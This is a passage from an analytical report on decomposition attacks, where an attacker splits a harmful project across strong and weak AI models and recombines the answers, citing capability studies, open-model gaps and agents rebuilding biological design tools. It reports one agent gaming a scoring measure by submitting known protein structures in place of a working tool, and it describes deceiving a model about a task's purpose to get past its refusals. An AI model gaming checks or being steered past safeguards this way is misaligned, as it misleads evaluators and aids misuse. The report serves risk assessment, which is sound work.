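An attacker can also lie to the model about the purpose of the job. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did this, and Claude handled much of the planning and combining of the pieces. But if the attacker gives the model the whole job under a false purpose, the provider has a record of the whole job, and the attacker loses much of the concealment that splitting it up would provide.

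Refusals can restrict legitimate researchers in the same way. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues tested whether agents could rebuild biological software. Claude Fable 5 refused, so they used the strongest models that would attempt the task, including two open ones. Those models did well on two of the three tools. Losing access to the best model therefore seriously limits users only when the next best model can't do the task.

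### A million steps without an error

A weak model can carry out a very long task if someone has already divided it into simple steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

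The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For each move, a fresh copy of the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. It kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it made all the moves correctly this way.

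Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With 99.9% accuracy per step and no voting, the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

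Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If it gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces that to 23%. An attacker can't use voting to replace knowledge that the weak model lacks.

The puzzle also avoids most of what makes recombination difficult:

- The researchers supplied the strategy. They did this deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one.
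- The position of the disks contains everything that matters for the next move. On the greenhouse project, an early choice of power supply can cause trouble ten steps later.
- Every move has one right answer in a fixed format, so software can count the votes. Two good watering programs might not have a single line in common.
- Errors were almost independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Models often repeat one another's mistakes on questions of fact.

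Even here, one step took 18 rounds of voting. In open-ended work, every attempt at a step like that could be wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the planning as well. In a preliminary version, some agents split a problem in two, others voted on the best split, and others joined the answers. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but arithmetic has fixed rules for splitting problems and joining answers. The team acknowledges that some important problems may not divide into such small steps, or may take too much computing to divide.

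Where such a division does exist, a decomposition attack may be unnecessary. If a small model can do every step, the attacker can run the whole process on an open model without sending fragments to a strong one. Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in giving each agent only a narrow view of the task, because it limits what the agent can do. But the same narrow view also prevents a strong model from recognising a harmful project.

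### How long a project an agent can finish

Tests of complete projects are better evidence about open-ended work. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

These tests are relevant to recombination because METR chooses tasks that people can't easily divide into independent pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem. To succeed, an agent has to keep track of how the parts affect one another.

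GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR later found that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and added much longer ones for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

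The trend is more certain than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed earlier METR data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

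On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the last group, so an attacker can't count on succeeding at such a task by trying twice.

METR's standard tasks also have clear instructions and results that software can check. Agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tasks from the November update that need more judgement. In one, models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An assembler who can't test the result has to rely on this kind of judgement.

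The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work because it gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This improvement undermines any claim that AI can do only fragments of a job.

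Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the freelance projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. But a project that falls short of a professional's standard can still be useful, and may be good enough for an attacker.

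Stronger models can also save time for a person assembling the answers. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. They could measure their progress after each change, so the gain might be smaller on a project that is hard to test.

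In all these tests, the agent received the whole task and did not refuse it, so the results suggest what an attacker could do with an equally capable unrestricted model.

### What better open models change

The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. Refusals hardly affected the tests. Developers can't withdraw an open model once they have released it.

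The gap between open and closed models may have widened again since then. AISI warned that open models might not match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. Later in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, performed well below the latest closed models.

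If open models also lagged closed ones by four to seven months on METR's tasks, they would be between one and two doublings behind. An open model's horizon would then be roughly 10 to 19 hours when the best closed model's was 40. This estimate is rough because the lag may differ outside cybersecurity. But even a 10-hour horizon is several times longer than GPT-5's in 2025.

A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model can succeed and the attacker can recognise a success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than several closed models.

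As open models improve, decomposition attacks become more likely to succeed but also less necessary. The table gives invented success rates for the same set of harmful tasks:

| | With an older open model | With a better open model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 10% | 60% |
| Weak model with a strong model's fragments | 50% | 75% |
| Uplift from the fragments | 40 points | 15 points |

The better open model plans and assembles better, so the attack succeeds more often. It can also do more of the tasks by itself, so the fragments add less. The uplift fell by more than half while an attacker's best chance of success rose from 50% to 75%, so someone who tracked only the uplift would miss the increase.

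A better open model therefore reduces what a provider can achieve by blocking fragments. Perfect blocking would reduce the success rate from 50% to 10% with the older open model, but only from 75% to 60% with the better one. Most of the remaining danger would come from a model the provider doesn't control.

Uplift can also rise when open models improve. Suppose an even older model succeeded 2% of the time alone and 5% with fragments, because it could barely use the answers. Replacing it with the model in the first column would raise the uplift from 3 points to 40. Uplift would therefore be greatest when the weak model can plan the work and combine the answers but can't answer the hard questions itself. A new strong model could also restore some uplift by giving better answers. But more capable models don't always do better on split-up work. Kothamasu and colleagues found that some stronger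 agents completed fewer tasks than smaller ones.

Training a weak model on a strong model's harmless answers is another way to combine them.

### Rebuilding biological software

Physical projects increasingly depend on specialised software. Biological AI tools, for example, can propose new proteins or other molecules, and some developers restrict access to their tools to prevent misuse. Withholding the code offers less protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from its published description.

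Muthupandiyan and colleagues, from AISI and SecureBio, tested this in October 2026. Four agents each tried to rebuild selected functions of three tools. They received either the abstract of the paper describing the tool or the full paper, together with the training data. They had no internet access and 12 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure. The table gives the range of the agents' average scores when they had the full paper:

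| Tool | Score relative to the original | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 99% to 101% | $13 |
| Designing protein sequences | 77% to 110% | $19 |
| Generating protein structures | 0% to 23%, excluding one agent | $31 |

A score above 100% doesn't mean the rebuilt tool was better overall, because the agents could focus on the one measure being scored. The excluded agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 100% on the most complex tool without rebuilding it. It submitted a collection of known protein structures instead of a program that generated new ones, which would have looked like the best result to anyone who checked only the score.

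The original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same 12-hour limit, so the agents' failures on that tool don't prove that agents can't rebuild it. The agents may have needed more computing time.

The study gives some support to the accumulation view, because agents did well with very little information. On the protein-sequence tool, they averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper, so they could fill in most of what the abstract left out. But some may have remembered the tool from their training. An AI judge found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts on the protein-sequence tool and 3 of the 24 on the small-molecule tool, whose code isn't public. The agents matched the small-molecule tool from the abstract alone, though the measure was easy to do well on.

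For simpler tools, agents have removed much of the need for a skilled programmer. Rebuilding one well-known protein program had previously taken dozens of academics. But the researchers supplied the training data and a way to measure progress, and an attacker might have neither. The researchers also scored only some of each tool's functions and didn't make any of the proposed molecules to see whether they worked.

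An attacker who has a tool may also be unable to use it well. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that seven agents could manage the first steps of choosing and running biological tools. They concluded that this could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but that researchers still had to test whether agents could produce good designs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* likewise argues that agents let less experienced researchers use such tools. Even with an agent's help, a user might not be able to tell a good design from a bad one.

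### Robots and remote laboratories

Laboratory automation could help with the physical work that software can't do. A remote laboratory does this work for customers who send it instructions. In an AI-directed laboratory, a model chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the model uses the measurements to choose the next one. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, expects agents to coordinate more of this process, from planning experiments to improving them after each result.

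If the gardener could send a design to a workshop with a pottery robot, the clearest gain would be that they no longer needed the manual skill to use a wheel. The robot could also repeat a movement exactly and record the conditions each time, which would make failures easier to explain. Better answers from a model would then help the gardener more, as they would with ready-shaped pots.

Automation would help less with bad plans. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about half of the people in the AI group who requested DNA materials ended with a plan that couldn't have worked. A robot given the same instructions would still have made the wrong thing, though it might have helped people who failed despite having a workable plan. An agent that also planned the experiments might help both groups, if it could recognise from the results that the plan was wrong.

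Agents would speed up some steps more than others. A robotic workshop could test a hundred glazes at once, but the pots would still need a week to dry. Many biological processes also take a fixed amount of time. Running more experiments in parallel helps when the agent has many ideas to compare, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Machines also need people to set them up, supply materials and repair them. A laboratory designed for common procedures may need changes to do an unusual one, and the people who make those changes need the practical knowledge that automation was supposed to replace. An attacker who builds a private laboratory has to find that expertise. One who uses a remote laboratory can rely on its staff, but they can ask what the work is for and refuse to do it.
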